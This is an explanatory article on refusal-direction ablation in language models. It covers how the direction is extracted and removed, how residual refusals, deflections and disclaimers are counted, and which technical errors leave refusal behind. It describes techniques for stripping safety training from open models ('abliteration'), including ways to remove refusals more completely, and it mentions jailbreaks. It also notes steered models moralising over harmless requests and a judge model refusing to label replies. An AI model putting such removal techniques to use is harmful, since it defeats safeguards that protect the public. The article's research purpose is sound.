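# What safety behaviour remains after a language model's refusal direction is removed

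## How a refusal direction is found and removed

A chat model is a large language model that developers train first on ordinary text and then to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Most chat models also refuse some requests, and will usually not help a user commit fraud, for example. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced much of this behaviour in 13 open chat models to one direction in the models' activations, which are the lists of numbers a network computes while turning a request into a reply. When they erased that direction, which researchers now call the refusal direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests.

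Models often keep some safety behaviour after their refusal direction is removed. They still plainly refuse some requests, and they respond to others by changing the subject, adding warnings or staying so vague that the user learns little. How much of this behaviour remains varies by model and by kind of request. Researchers disagree about why it remains, and much of the disagreement is about exactly what the removal deletes.

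### How chat models learn to refuse

Refusal comes mostly from the later training. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic method, in which the developer pairs harmful queries with refusals and fine-tunes the model on the pairs, adjusting its weights until a refusal becomes the likely reply. Developers have built more elaborate methods around this one. *RISA* (2026), a paper on calibrating refusals, describes how InstructGPT's developers combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that process, people rank replies, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and the language model learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization drops the second model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse replies.

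These methods shape a model's outputs without specifying how the network computes a refusal, and the mechanism it learns can be cruder than the developer intended. Xue and colleagues argue that models learn to refuse on linguistic cues that happened to accompany the harmful training examples, some of them innocent, and so refuse harmless requests that contain the same cues. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) used three methods to train three models to refuse (plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and preference optimization) and found that the method changed how the network computed refusal, beyond any effect of the training data. So there was no guarantee that chat models from different developers would share one simple internal structure for refusal.

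### The residual stream

This research relies on the description of transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result back to it. Attention sublayers bring in information from other tokens, and MLP sublayers work on each token separately. The running total, called the residual stream, is the starting code plus everything the layers have added so far. After the last layer, the network converts it into a prediction of the next token.

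The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can store different information in different parts of the space. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues studied toy models of at most two layers, but the additive stream is part of the architecture, so large models have it too.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, points out that later layers respond non-linearly to what is added to the residual stream. If a vector is added at one layer, the change a few layers later will not be that vector or any simple function of it. Experiments that add or delete directions therefore can't be justified by the architecture, only by measurements of what the model does afterwards.

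### Concepts as directions

A direction in this space is a vector of length one. The dot product of an activation with this vector measures how far the activation lies along the direction, and is negative if it lies the opposite way. The linear representation hypothesis is that a concept can correspond to a direction, so that this number measures how strongly the concept is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a picture of the Matterhorn, whose activation would lie far along the directions for "tallness", "peak" and "pyramid".

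*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the idea's prominence to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". In a later and more striking case, researchers strengthened a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model's text shifted towards the subject of the bridge.

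There are good counterexamples to the strong claim that every feature a network uses is a direction. For example, some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong claim almost certainly false for transformers, but grants that directions approximate some human-readable concepts well enough to be useful. Lee and colleagues list refusal among the concepts that researchers have reported to be linearly represented, in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 2 13B. They also hold that such a report has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the network, the definition of the concept and the dataset. "The refusal direction" is therefore shorthand for a direction in one model, found at one layer by comparing two particular sets of requests.

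Directions for different concepts also don't have to be perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows how a network could store "cat" and "happy" along overlapping directions and still recover each one perfectly, because the direction used to read a concept can differ from the one used to store it. Deleting one concept's stored direction can therefore also remove part of any concept whose direction overlaps with it.

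### The difference in means

To find a refusal direction, the experimenter runs the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and records the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, usually the last token before the reply begins. Averaging each set and subtracting gives the difference in means:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests)

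Dividing r by its length gives the unit vector r̂. For example, suppose a stream has only three numbers. Two harmful requests produce (4, 1, 0) and (2, 3, 2), with mean (3, 2, 1), and two harmless ones produce (1, 2, 1) and (−1, 2, 1), with mean (0, 2, 1). The difference r is (3, 0, 0), which has length 3, so r̂ is (1, 0, 0). Averaging cancels the differences between the two harmful requests, and subtracting the harmless mean leaves what separates the two groups.

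This yields one candidate direction for every layer. Arditi and colleagues tried the candidates on further harmful requests and kept the best one for each model. According to their first write-up, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, posted in April 2024, the harmful requests came from three public collections and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions.

Subtracting the means captures every systematic difference between the two sets. Harmful requests have different subjects and vocabulary, the model may represent them as dangerous, and it is about to refuse them. The subtraction cannot separate these differences. To establish that a candidate is a "refusal direction", experimenters then change the activations along it and check whether refusal changes.

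Researchers still use the recipe, with variations. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies it to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them rather than by whether they were labelled harmful. The two ways of sorting agree on most prompts but differ when a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. Those are the cases that would show whether a direction tracks harm or refusal.

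### Directional ablation and steering

Directional ablation sets the component of an activation x along r̂ to zero:

x' = x − (r̂·x) r̂

If x = (3, 4, 1) and r̂ = (1, 0, 0), the dot product r̂·x is 3, so the operation subtracts 3 × (1, 0, 0) and leaves (0, 4, 1). The second and third numbers stay the same because the operation itself doesn't change anything perpendicular to r̂. In a residual stream with thousands of dimensions, that covers all but one dimension.

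Real refusal directions do not line up so neatly with one coordinate, and ablating an inaccurate direction can leave much of the refusal signal in place. Suppose that refusal in the toy model ran along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 1) has a component of 5 along that direction. Ablating (1, 0, 0) instead gives (0, 4, 1), which still has a component of 3.2 along the true direction. The ablation fully removes the chosen direction but leaves 64% of the refusal signal.

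Arditi and colleagues applied the ablation at every layer and every token, because if they removed the component only once, the next layer could add it back. An experimenter can also make an equivalent change to the weights, so that no part of the network can write along r̂.

Ablating r̂ everywhere leaves the residual stream with no component along r̂ at any depth, so any refusal that still occurs must depend on components perpendicular to it. Those components may have been present before ablation, or they may be new, because the later layers are non-linear and can respond to the altered input with outputs they would not otherwise have produced.

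Zero may not be the right value to aim for. If activations on harmless requests typically sat at −2 along r̂ and those on harmful requests at 3, zero would lie between the two groups and would not mean "no refusal". *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises the more general concern that the vector left after projection may not lie anywhere meaningful for the network. One model in that paper, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense under ablation.

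Steering instead adds a multiple of the direction, x' = x + αr̂, to increase the behaviour. The 2024 write-up describes a variant that sets the component along r̂ on harmless requests to the average measured on harmful ones. In the toy example that average is 3, so the harmless activation (−1, 2, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), which happens to be the harmful mean. The intervention changed activations only at the layer the direction came from, whereas the ablation covered the whole network.

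### What Arditi and colleagues found in 2024

Arditi and colleagues presented the work at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The 13 models came from several families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. All are now old, so the results are best read as a record of how earlier models behaved. The main test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark covering ten categories, including fraud, malware, privacy and disinformation.

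Refusal fell sharply under ablation in every model. Exact figures are available for Llama-3 8B. Stock refusal phrases appeared in 95% of its replies before ablation and 1% after, while Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 judged 97% of replies safe before and 15% after. The gap between 1% and 15% suggests that some replies contained no stock refusal phrase but were still judged safe, so some form of safe output remained. On HarmBench, another benchmark, the effect of ablation varied by model.

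Adding the direction caused refusals of harmless instructions from Alpaca. Under steering, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying this would be unethical and potentially harmful, and called gamification in education inappropriate. These two examples are hand-picked, but they show that adding the direction can make the model give moral reasons for refusing, even when the request offers no basis for them.

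The direction is close to necessary for refusal if ablating it stops refusal, and close to sufficient if adding it produces refusal. The write-up treats the finding that adding it produces refusal as unsurprising. In 2023, Zou and colleagues had already raised refusals of harmless requests in the model Vicuna 13B by 8 percentage points by adding a harmfulness direction. Neel Nanda, a co-author, said in a later review that people often wrongly credit the paper with inventing steering vectors. He had thought it close to common knowledge that most concepts are single directions, and had not expected the result to be a big deal. By his count, about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face now have "abliterated" in their names, after an adaptation of the technique.

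The write-up also reports that harmful and harmless requests fell into separate groups along the axis of greatest variation in the activations, and that from a certain layer onwards this axis coincided with the difference in means. It presents this as strong evidence that refusal occupies a single dimension, but the evidence seems weaker than that. One axis dominates the contrast between these two sets of requests, but there may be smaller differences along other axes, and the contrast alone does not show how the model refuses requests.

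Arditi and colleagues claim that a direction with these effects exists in each model they tried, but not that they found the best one. They say their extraction method relies on heuristics and could probably be improved. They also do not claim to know what the direction means. "Refusal direction" is a convenient label, and the direction may represent harm, danger, or nothing a person would recognise. According to an appendix, it is already present in base models, before any chat training. This fits the suspicion that safety training uses an existing distinction rather than building a new one. They left open how the network computes the direction from a request and how it turns the direction into the words of a refusal.

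### What a remainder could mean

Some refusals still persist in newer experiments. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that removed a refusal direction by degrees, in which refusals in ordinary conversation often persisted across the whole usable range of removal strengths. What does it show about a model when it still refuses, deflects or hedges after this operation?

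There are four main explanations for the safety behaviour that remains after a refusal direction is removed. On the one-direction view, refusal depends on a single direction, and some of it remains because the experimenter estimated that direction badly or removed it incompletely, as in the toy case where 3.2 units out of 5 survived. The several-directions view holds that refusal depends on several directions at once and that the remainder comes from those left in place. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found evidence of distinct directions for different types of refusal, along with a large component that they share. On the compensation view, the model refuses by a route that becomes active only once the main one is cut, which would make the remainder partly a product of the experiment. The separate-recognition view is that the model represents the harmfulness of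 a request separately from the decision to refuse it, so recognition survives the ablation and affects the reply. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) bases a training defence for code-writing models on the same distinction.

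## What remains after removal, and how it is counted

The four explanations differ on why safety behaviour remains after ablation, but how much of it researchers find depends heavily on how they count it. The usual measure is residual refusal, the share of harmful requests that a model still refuses. Some researchers compute it by searching the replies for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and others have a second model label each reply. The two methods can give very different results, mostly because much of the remaining safety behaviour is neither a plain refusal nor a plain answer.

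### The forms a remainder takes

If someone asks a chat model to write a fake doctor's note so they can skip work, an explicit refusal would be "I can't help with forging a medical document."

A deflection withholds the note without explicitly refusing, for example: "Needing a break is very common. Have you thought about asking your manager for a personal day?" This reply is friendly and contains no refusal phrase.

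The model may also give a warning in the third person: "Forged medical notes are a serious matter, and employees who use them can lose their jobs." This describes the act but not what the model will or won't do. The reply is a deflection if it ends there, but if the model goes on to write the note, the warning is a disclaimer.

A model might reply, "Using a forged note may be illegal. Here is the text you asked for", and then give the complete note. Someone measuring danger would count this as compliance, but the disclaimer is relevant to whether the model still recognises the request as harmful.

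Partial compliance is harder to identify. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive different kinds of refusal, defines it as general, non-actionable information with no explicit sign of refusal, which creates an illusion of compliance. For example, a model asked to write a sick note might reply, "Such notes usually carry a date, the name of the clinic and a statement that the patient was unfit for work." The reply describes the note but doesn't provide one.

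Researchers classify these replies by different rules. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) counts a deflection with no substance as a refusal, and a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusal in English and Somali, also counts a bare safety warning as a refusal. It counts partial compliance as compliance, whereas *Let Them Down Easy!* counts it as a type of refusal. Either choice is defensible, but refusal rates based on different rules aren't comparable.

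A measured refusal rate can depend heavily on which replies count as refusals. *RefusalBench* (2026) used a panel of three judge models to sort replies to biology questions into five classes. Direct and indirect refusals made up 30.2% of the replies. Adding partial compliance (15.8%) and non-responsive replies (1.3%) brought the total to 47.3%. The models had not undergone ablation, but the total for ablated models would depend on the same choice.

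### Replies that fail for other reasons

A user can also fail to get a useful answer because the model no longer works properly or lacks the necessary knowledge. Neither is safety behaviour, but both can be counted as refusals.

Incoherent output is easier to recognise. If an edit damages the model, the reply to the request for a doctor's note might be "note note the doctor the the of". *SomaliBench Eval* puts gibberish in a separate "unclear" class. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 440 unsafe requests, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains nothing that fulfils the request, so nonsense counts too. That works for measuring whether the user got help, but it would mislead someone studying ablation, because an edit that wrecked the model would appear to have left its refusals intact.

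Replies cut off at the length limit also make the refusal rate depend on how they are counted. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) describes a judge that labels each reply as refusal, compliance or unfinished. On 150 HarmBench requests, the unedited model gave 138 refusals, 5 compliant replies and 7 unfinished ones. Its refusal rate was therefore 92%, but counting unfinished replies as refusals would have raised it to 96.7%. On 100 harmless requests, the same change would have raised the rate from 5% to 26%.

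Lack of knowledge is harder to separate from unwillingness. A model might comply fully and still write a doctor's note that no employer would accept, because it lacks knowledge of what such notes look like. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a security study in which projecting out a single vector raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but the task score only from 0.46 to 0.50. The edit therefore increased willingness far more than ability. One vague reply often isn't enough to tell whether the model is withholding detail or lacks it. Asking it for the same level of detail on a comparable harmless subject would help.

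### What each scoring method catches

The oldest method is a search for set phrases. Arditi and colleagues compiled a list of strings common in refusals, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI", and counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of them. The search takes little compute, and anyone can repeat it exactly. It catches stock refusals but misses deflections and unusually worded refusals. It also wrongly counts as a refusal a full answer that opens with "As an AI, I must point out that this may be illegal".

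The phrase search did not measure whether a reply was coherent or contained anything harmful, so the paper also used the safety score from Llama Guard 2. Llama Guard 2 judged 15% of Llama-3 8B's replies safe after ablation, but this figure is not a refusal rate either, because a harmfulness classifier can also label a reply safe when the model deflected, gave harmless generalities or produced nonsense.

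A refusal judge is a model trained or instructed to classify whether a reply declines the request. *WildGuard* (2024) introduced a widely used one, which gives separate labels for harmful requests, harmful replies and refusals. It can detect a deflection that contains no set phrase, but its refusal label is still yes or no, so replies with disclaimers or partial answers must be counted as either refusals or non-refusals.

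Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, proposed scoring how useful a reply would be to the person asking. A judge model decides whether the reply is a refusal (1 or 0), then rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5. The method rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and combines them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does an incoherent reply with the lowest rating on both scales. For a reply rated 3 for specificity and 5 for being convincing, the formula rescales the ratings to 0.5 and 1 and averages them, giving (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A convincing reply with no specifics can still reach 0.5, so a vague partial answer may score higher than it should.

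Souly and colleagues were responding to inflated claims about jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. One earlier paper had reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They had five people rate each of 1,361 replies to jailbreak prompts from 1 to 5, and rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1. Phrase matching, which treats every reply without a refusal phrase as a success, overrated the replies by 0.48 on average. Its ranking of the jailbreak methods also correlated negatively with the human ranking, at −0.39. Their own scorer and HarmBench's classifier were each off by 0.01 on average.

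Part of the reason was that the jailbreaks that made models most willing to answer also tended to make them less capable. GPT-4o did worse on ordinary multiple-choice questions when the researchers put the questions inside those prompts. The size of this bias may be different for ablated models, because the tests used 2024 models and ablation doesn't change the user's prompt. Young found that degenerate replies were rare in more recent edited models, at no more than 0.6% for any of the main ones.

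### One hundred invented replies

The table below shows 100 hypothetical replies from one model after ablation. In this example, the refusal judge counts partial compliance as compliance, and the harmfulness classifier flags only replies that make a real attempt to provide the requested content.

| Kind of reply | Replies | Contain a set phrase | Judged refused | Classified safe | Usefulness of each |
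|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit refusal | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Deflection | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Warning with no answer | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Disclaimer, then full answer | 20 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial compliance | 15 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.5 |
| Full answer | 32 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fluent but wrong answer | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Incoherent | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **100** | **22** | **25** | **43** | **mean 0.61** |

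The residual refusal rate is 22% by phrase search and 25% by the judge. The judge's figure would rise to 40% if partial compliance counted as refusal. The phrase search figure would fall to 13% if the search covered only the beginning of each reply and nine of the twelve disclaimers with a set phrase came at the end. The classifier labels 43% of the replies safe, including three that are gibberish.

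The refusal rates from the phrase search (22%) and the judge (25%) are close only by coincidence. The two methods agree on just 10 refusals. The phrase search also counts 12 answers with disclaimers, while the judge also counts 15 deflections and warnings. They therefore disagree on 27 replies, but the errors run in opposite directions and nearly cancel out in the totals.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

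κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the phrase search and the judge agree on 73 of 100 replies. If they had labelled replies as refusals at random, at the same rates of 22% and 25%, they would agree on 0.22 × 0.25 + 0.78 × 0.75 = 64% of them, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.25. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

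### Agreement with human readers

The largest comparison with human labels comes from Xie and colleagues. Six of them labelled 7,040 replies from 2024-era models as fulfilling or refusing the request, and the team tested automatic methods on 4,400 of these. Phrase matching agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.37, Llama Guard 2 at 0.39, HarmBench's classifier at 0.53 and WildGuard at 0.61. GPT-4o, given instructions but no fine-tuning, reached 0.79. Language models fine-tuned on the remaining human labels did best, at 0.81 to 0.84, including some with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

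Two later papers ran smaller checks. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), on biosecurity risks, used 200 replies from 32 models. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* used replies to XSTest, which tests whether models refuse safe requests that sound unsafe.

| Kappa against human labels | Phrase matching | WildGuard | Judge fine-tuned on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.81–0.84 |
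| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 0.54 | not tested | 0.80 |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 0.80 | 0.93 | not tested |

The methods rank in a consistent order, but their scores vary, probably in large part because the replies being scored differ. Half the replies in the first row answered requests that Xie and colleagues had translated, encoded or rewritten persuasively, which led to odd replies, such as lists that looked helpful but resolved nothing. The third row covers only replies on which the human labellers agreed, so it leaves out the hard cases. Citing the 0.93 as WildGuard's accuracy on ablated models would go far beyond the evidence.

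*A Blind Spot in Alignment* found that 93% of the replies flagged by phrase matching were refusals, but that the method missed 41 of the 94 refusals in the sample, mostly indirect ones. This is a serious weakness for measuring the safety behaviour that remains after removal, because some of that behaviour consists of deflections.

Judge models seem to err in the other direction, by undercounting compliance. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check in which one author labelled 100 replies, with the sample weighted towards difficult ones. Two judge models gave the same verdict as each other on 89 of the replies, and that verdict differed from the author's on eight. In seven of those eight, the judges labelled the reply refused or partial and the author labelled it compliant. Young also cites a hand audit in which a judge counted too many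 refusals among answers that included disclaimers.

Some judges also refuse to label replies. When Xie and colleagues asked Llama-3 8B to reason step by step before labelling, its kappa fell to −0.51, because it often reacted to the unsafe request and declined to give a verdict. The same problem occurred on a smaller scale in *SomaliBench Eval*, where the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, declined to label 34 of 800 replies and a person labelled them instead.

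Human raters also disagree sometimes, but they agree reasonably well when compliance and refusal are separate questions. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two raters judged separately whether each of 300 replies complied and whether it refused, so a reply could be marked as doing neither. They agreed on 89% of replies for compliance and 90% for refusal, with kappas of about 0.8. They agreed on 85% for coherence, but kappa was only 0.24 because nearly every reply was coherent, which made agreement by chance very likely.

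### How ablation changes the counts

As part of a larger study of whether newer releases resist removal, Young compared phrase matching with WildGuard on replies from ten original models and 42 edited versions. Most of the edits removed one or more refusal directions, and the rest used an optimisation method that doesn't estimate a direction. Each model was given 972 harmful requests and could use up to 512 tokens per reply.

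On the original models, phrase matching and WildGuard disagreed on 8% of replies, and kappa was 0.73. On the edited models, they disagreed on 28%, and kappa fell to 0.39. Phrase matching over the whole reply gave an average residual refusal of 39.9%, against 31.5% from WildGuard. Young attributes the difference to long answers that include safety phrases and disclaimers near the end, which WildGuard labels as compliance. When the phrase search covered only the first 100 tokens, the averages nearly matched, but the two methods still differed by 7 points for a typical model, with either one giving the higher figure.

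WildGuard's labels agreed much better with those of a second judge model, Qwen3Guard (kappa 0.82). This is some reason to prefer judges, though two judges can make the same mistakes. Young had no human labels for the edited models' replies and says the study can't determine which method is right when phrases and judges disagree.

A small experiment by Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, shows one way the methods can give different results. They studied Gemma-2-9B-IT, a 2024 Google model, using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits an activation into thousands of components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. At layer 20 of 42, they set to zero the 250 features most closely tied to questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its hidden instructions. Refusals of such requests protect confidentiality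 more than they prevent harm, but counting them poses the same problem.

After the ablation, the model still withheld an answer in 90% of its replies to these questions, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. Refusals fell from 65% to 40% of replies, deflections rose from 35% to 50%, and replies that were neither rose from 0% to 10%. A phrase-based classifier measured a larger drop in refusals, from 100% to 35%, because it no longer caught most of the deflections.

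The results were different for harmful requests. When Khindkar and Povarova removed the 250 features most closely tied to harmful content at the same layer, the share of replies that the phrase classifier counted as refusals fell from 100% to 55%. The judge had classed every reply as a refusal before the removal. Afterwards it classed 70% as refusals, 5% as deflections and 25% as neither, so the phrase classifier again missed some refusals.

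After the corresponding ablation at layer 31, 75% of replies were refusals, 15% were deflections and 10% were neither. Where the model had said "I cannot provide instructions", it now gave third-person warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". Other replies discussed legality and risk but still avoided the harmful content.

They also changed the wording of responses by adding a direction instead of removing one. For ten questions about the model itself, they added the difference between the mean activations on harmful and ordinary requests to the model's activations. The model still refused more than 80% of the questions, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same size, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2. Their word list includes stock refusals such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals.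 Still, if a direction partly controls how a refusal is worded, removing it can make a phrase search miss refusals without changing whether the model answers.

These results don't measure what ordinary directional ablation leaves behind. Khindkar and Povarova removed many features at one layer, while Arditi and colleagues removed one direction at every layer. Intervening at only one layer would probably leave more refusal in place. The samples were also tiny. The judge assessed 20 requests in each group, so the 15% deflection rate at layer 31 represents three replies.

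Disclaimers and partial answers are the least measured part of what remains. None of Arditi and colleagues, Khindkar and Povarova, or Young counted them directly after the removal of a single direction. In Young's data, which come closest, about 18% of the edited models' replies contained a refusal phrase but WildGuard did not label them refusals. Many of these are presumably answers with disclaimers, but some could be refusals that WildGuard missed, or answers that used a refusal phrase for another purpose.

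For the 32 larger edited models, 75% of the replies that WildGuard did not label as refusals were harmful according to HarmBench's classifier. The other quarter could include partial compliance, but also deflections that WildGuard missed, wrong answers, and replies that hit the length limit before reaching anything harmful. About two thirds of the non-refusing replies from all 42 edited models hit that limit.

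Safety disclaimers may also behave differently from general hedging. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), edited models from two families used fewer words of doubt than their originals on a decision task in Polish. The task gave the models nothing to refuse, and all the edited versions came from one uploader whose exact procedure isn't public. A model could plausibly lose some general caution and still attach a legal warning to a forged doctor's note.

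## The view that refusal has one direction and removal was incomplete

On the one-direction view, any refusal that survives ablation is due to errors in estimating or removing the direction. The best argument for this view is that experimenters can only estimate the direction, often from a few hundred prompts, and errors in the estimate can leave some refusal behind. We should therefore expect some refusal to remain even in a model with a single refusal mechanism, so it isn't evidence of a second mechanism until experimenters have ruled out these errors.

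The errors can be large. Young ran ten automated searches for the best edit of two small Qwen models, then repeated them with little changed except the random seed. The share of harmful requests that WildGuard labelled as refused changed by a median of 9.4 percentage points, and by 25.2 in the worst case. The models were the same both times, so the difference must come from the procedure. On the larger Qwen3.8-27B, the best of Young's four main edits left 14.0% of requests refused, while someone else's public edit of the same model left 1.4%. The public edit may have removed more than one direction, so this doesn't confirm the one-direction view, but it shows how much of the remaining refusal can be due to the edit.

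### A small error in the direction

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is the refusal signal, and the second reflects the subject, with positive values for chemistry and negative values for finance. The true refusal direction is (1, 0). The experimenter's harmful prompts involve more chemistry than the harmless ones, so the estimated direction is (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees off.

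A harmful request on a neutral subject produces the activation (10, 0). Its dot product with the estimate is 9.6, so ablation subtracts 9.6 × (0.96, 0.28) and leaves (0.78, −2.69). About 8% of the refusal signal remains. A harmful request about finance, with an equally strong refusal signal, produces (10, −5). Its dot product with the estimate is 8.2, so ablation leaves (2.13, −7.30), and 21% of the signal remains. If the model refused whenever the signal was above 1, it would answer the first request and refuse the second.

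This model has one refusal mechanism, but after the edit it refuses some subjects more than others. Uneven refusal across subjects is therefore not enough to show that a model has several mechanisms.

### Prompts that differ in more than harm

The harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in subject and phrasing too. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) measure how much the choice of harmless prompts can matter. They studied models that accept spoken requests, each made by attaching a speech component to a safety-trained language model. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject. For example, a request to write malware might be paired with a question about how security teams contain it.

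They measured a refusal margin, which compares how likely the first token of the model's reply is to open a refusal, such as "Sorry", with how likely it is to open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". A positive margin means the model leans towards refusing.

Foo and Lee ablated the direction at layer 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-Omni, which lowered the average margin on harmful requests by 7.10, from 6.85 to −0.25. However, they had computed the direction using harmless requests generated from templates and harmful requests with more natural wording, so it may have partly captured phrasing. When they recomputed it using naturally worded harmless requests, ablating it in the same model at the same layer lowered the margin by only 1.79, about a quarter as much.

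It isn't clear which set of prompts gives the better estimate. Young cites an experiment by Petrov in which a topic-matched harmless set gave no working refusal direction. The model's tendency to refuse may depend partly on the subject. If so, matching subjects would make the comparison cleaner but cancel some of the signal the experimenter wants, and the resulting direction might be worse for stopping refusals.

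### The wrong layer or token

A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests very well and still have little influence on refusal. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, Foo and Lee could tell the two kinds of request apart almost perfectly by their position along the direction, but ablating it there changed the margin by only 0.10. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* reports that the choice of layer also matters in text models. Intervening at a poorly chosen layer either did nothing or made the model produce nonsense, and the layers that worked were near the middle.

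Arditi and colleagues guarded against this by testing candidate directions from every layer and from several tokens after the user's request, where the chat format marks the start of the reply. They looked for a candidate that stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model's behaviour as little as possible.

An informal comparison of two edits of Qwen3.5-27B suggests that this testing matters. The maker of the first, a popular public edit, took the direction from a single layer and token chosen by rule of thumb and did not test alternatives. An independent experimenter made the second by running the full selection procedure on the same original model. Of 39 prompts meant to cause refusals, the original model refused 35, the first edit refused 7, and the second refused none.

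The experimenter counted refusals by phrase matching, and warned that a reply without "I can't" doesn't necessarily comply. A sample of the carefully edited model's replies suggested that they were genuine answers. The experimenter also acknowledged that the sample of 39 prompts was small. Even with no refusals, the true rate could be as high as about 9%. The difference between the edits is still probably real, because if they were equally effective, there would be only about a 1 in 64 chance of the same edit doing better on all seven prompts where their results differed.

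The careful edit doesn't seem to have worked better just because it damaged the model more. On one version of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common falsehoods, the model's score fell by 6.2 points after the careful edit and 7.0 after the crude one. But the two directions came from different layers and different tokens, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each choice mattered. The comparison also doesn't establish that no safety behaviour remained, because the experimenter did not count disclaimers or deflections.

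### When zero is not neutral

Even with a perfect direction, setting the component along it to zero can leave some signal. If harmless requests average −2 and harmful ones 3, ablation moves the harmful ones only 3 of the 5 units toward the original harmless average.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 produced nonsense under ordinary ablation, and this change restored coherent text. The result supports the claim that zero can be a bad target, but the problem it fixed was incoherence, not leftover refusal.

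The correction also did not give complete control. In Llama 3 8B, control was most reliable when the intervention overshot the averages by about half the distance between them. The paper suggests that the direction might have been flawed or that ablation might not erase all the information. In early tests, a more sophisticated erasure method did not help and often made results worse. This is mild evidence against the idea that better linear removal would eliminate the remaining safety behaviour.

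The correction also helps strengthen refusal. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety (2026)* measures activations relative to a neutral average and steers only those on the refusal side of that average.

### Directions that return through normalisation

Editing a model's weights has the same effect as ablating its activations only if each module's output goes straight into the residual stream. In Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1, the output first passes through a normalisation step that also multiplies each number by a separate learned factor, which can restore part of the direction the edit removed.

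For example, suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and an edited module outputs (4, −3). Their dot product is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so the edit appears to have worked. If the normalisation's learned factors are 1.5 and 0.5, the output becomes (6, −1.5), and the dot product becomes 3.6 − 1.2 = 2.4. The normalisation also divides by the output's overall size, which shrinks this number but doesn't make it zero. Ablating the activations in the residual stream avoids the problem because it acts after the normalisation.

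Young tested a correction for this leak on four models, using one kind of single-direction edit and WildGuard as the judge.

| Model | Change in refusal after correction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B | −3.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −7.5 |
| Gemma-2-27B | −4.2 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −19.9 |

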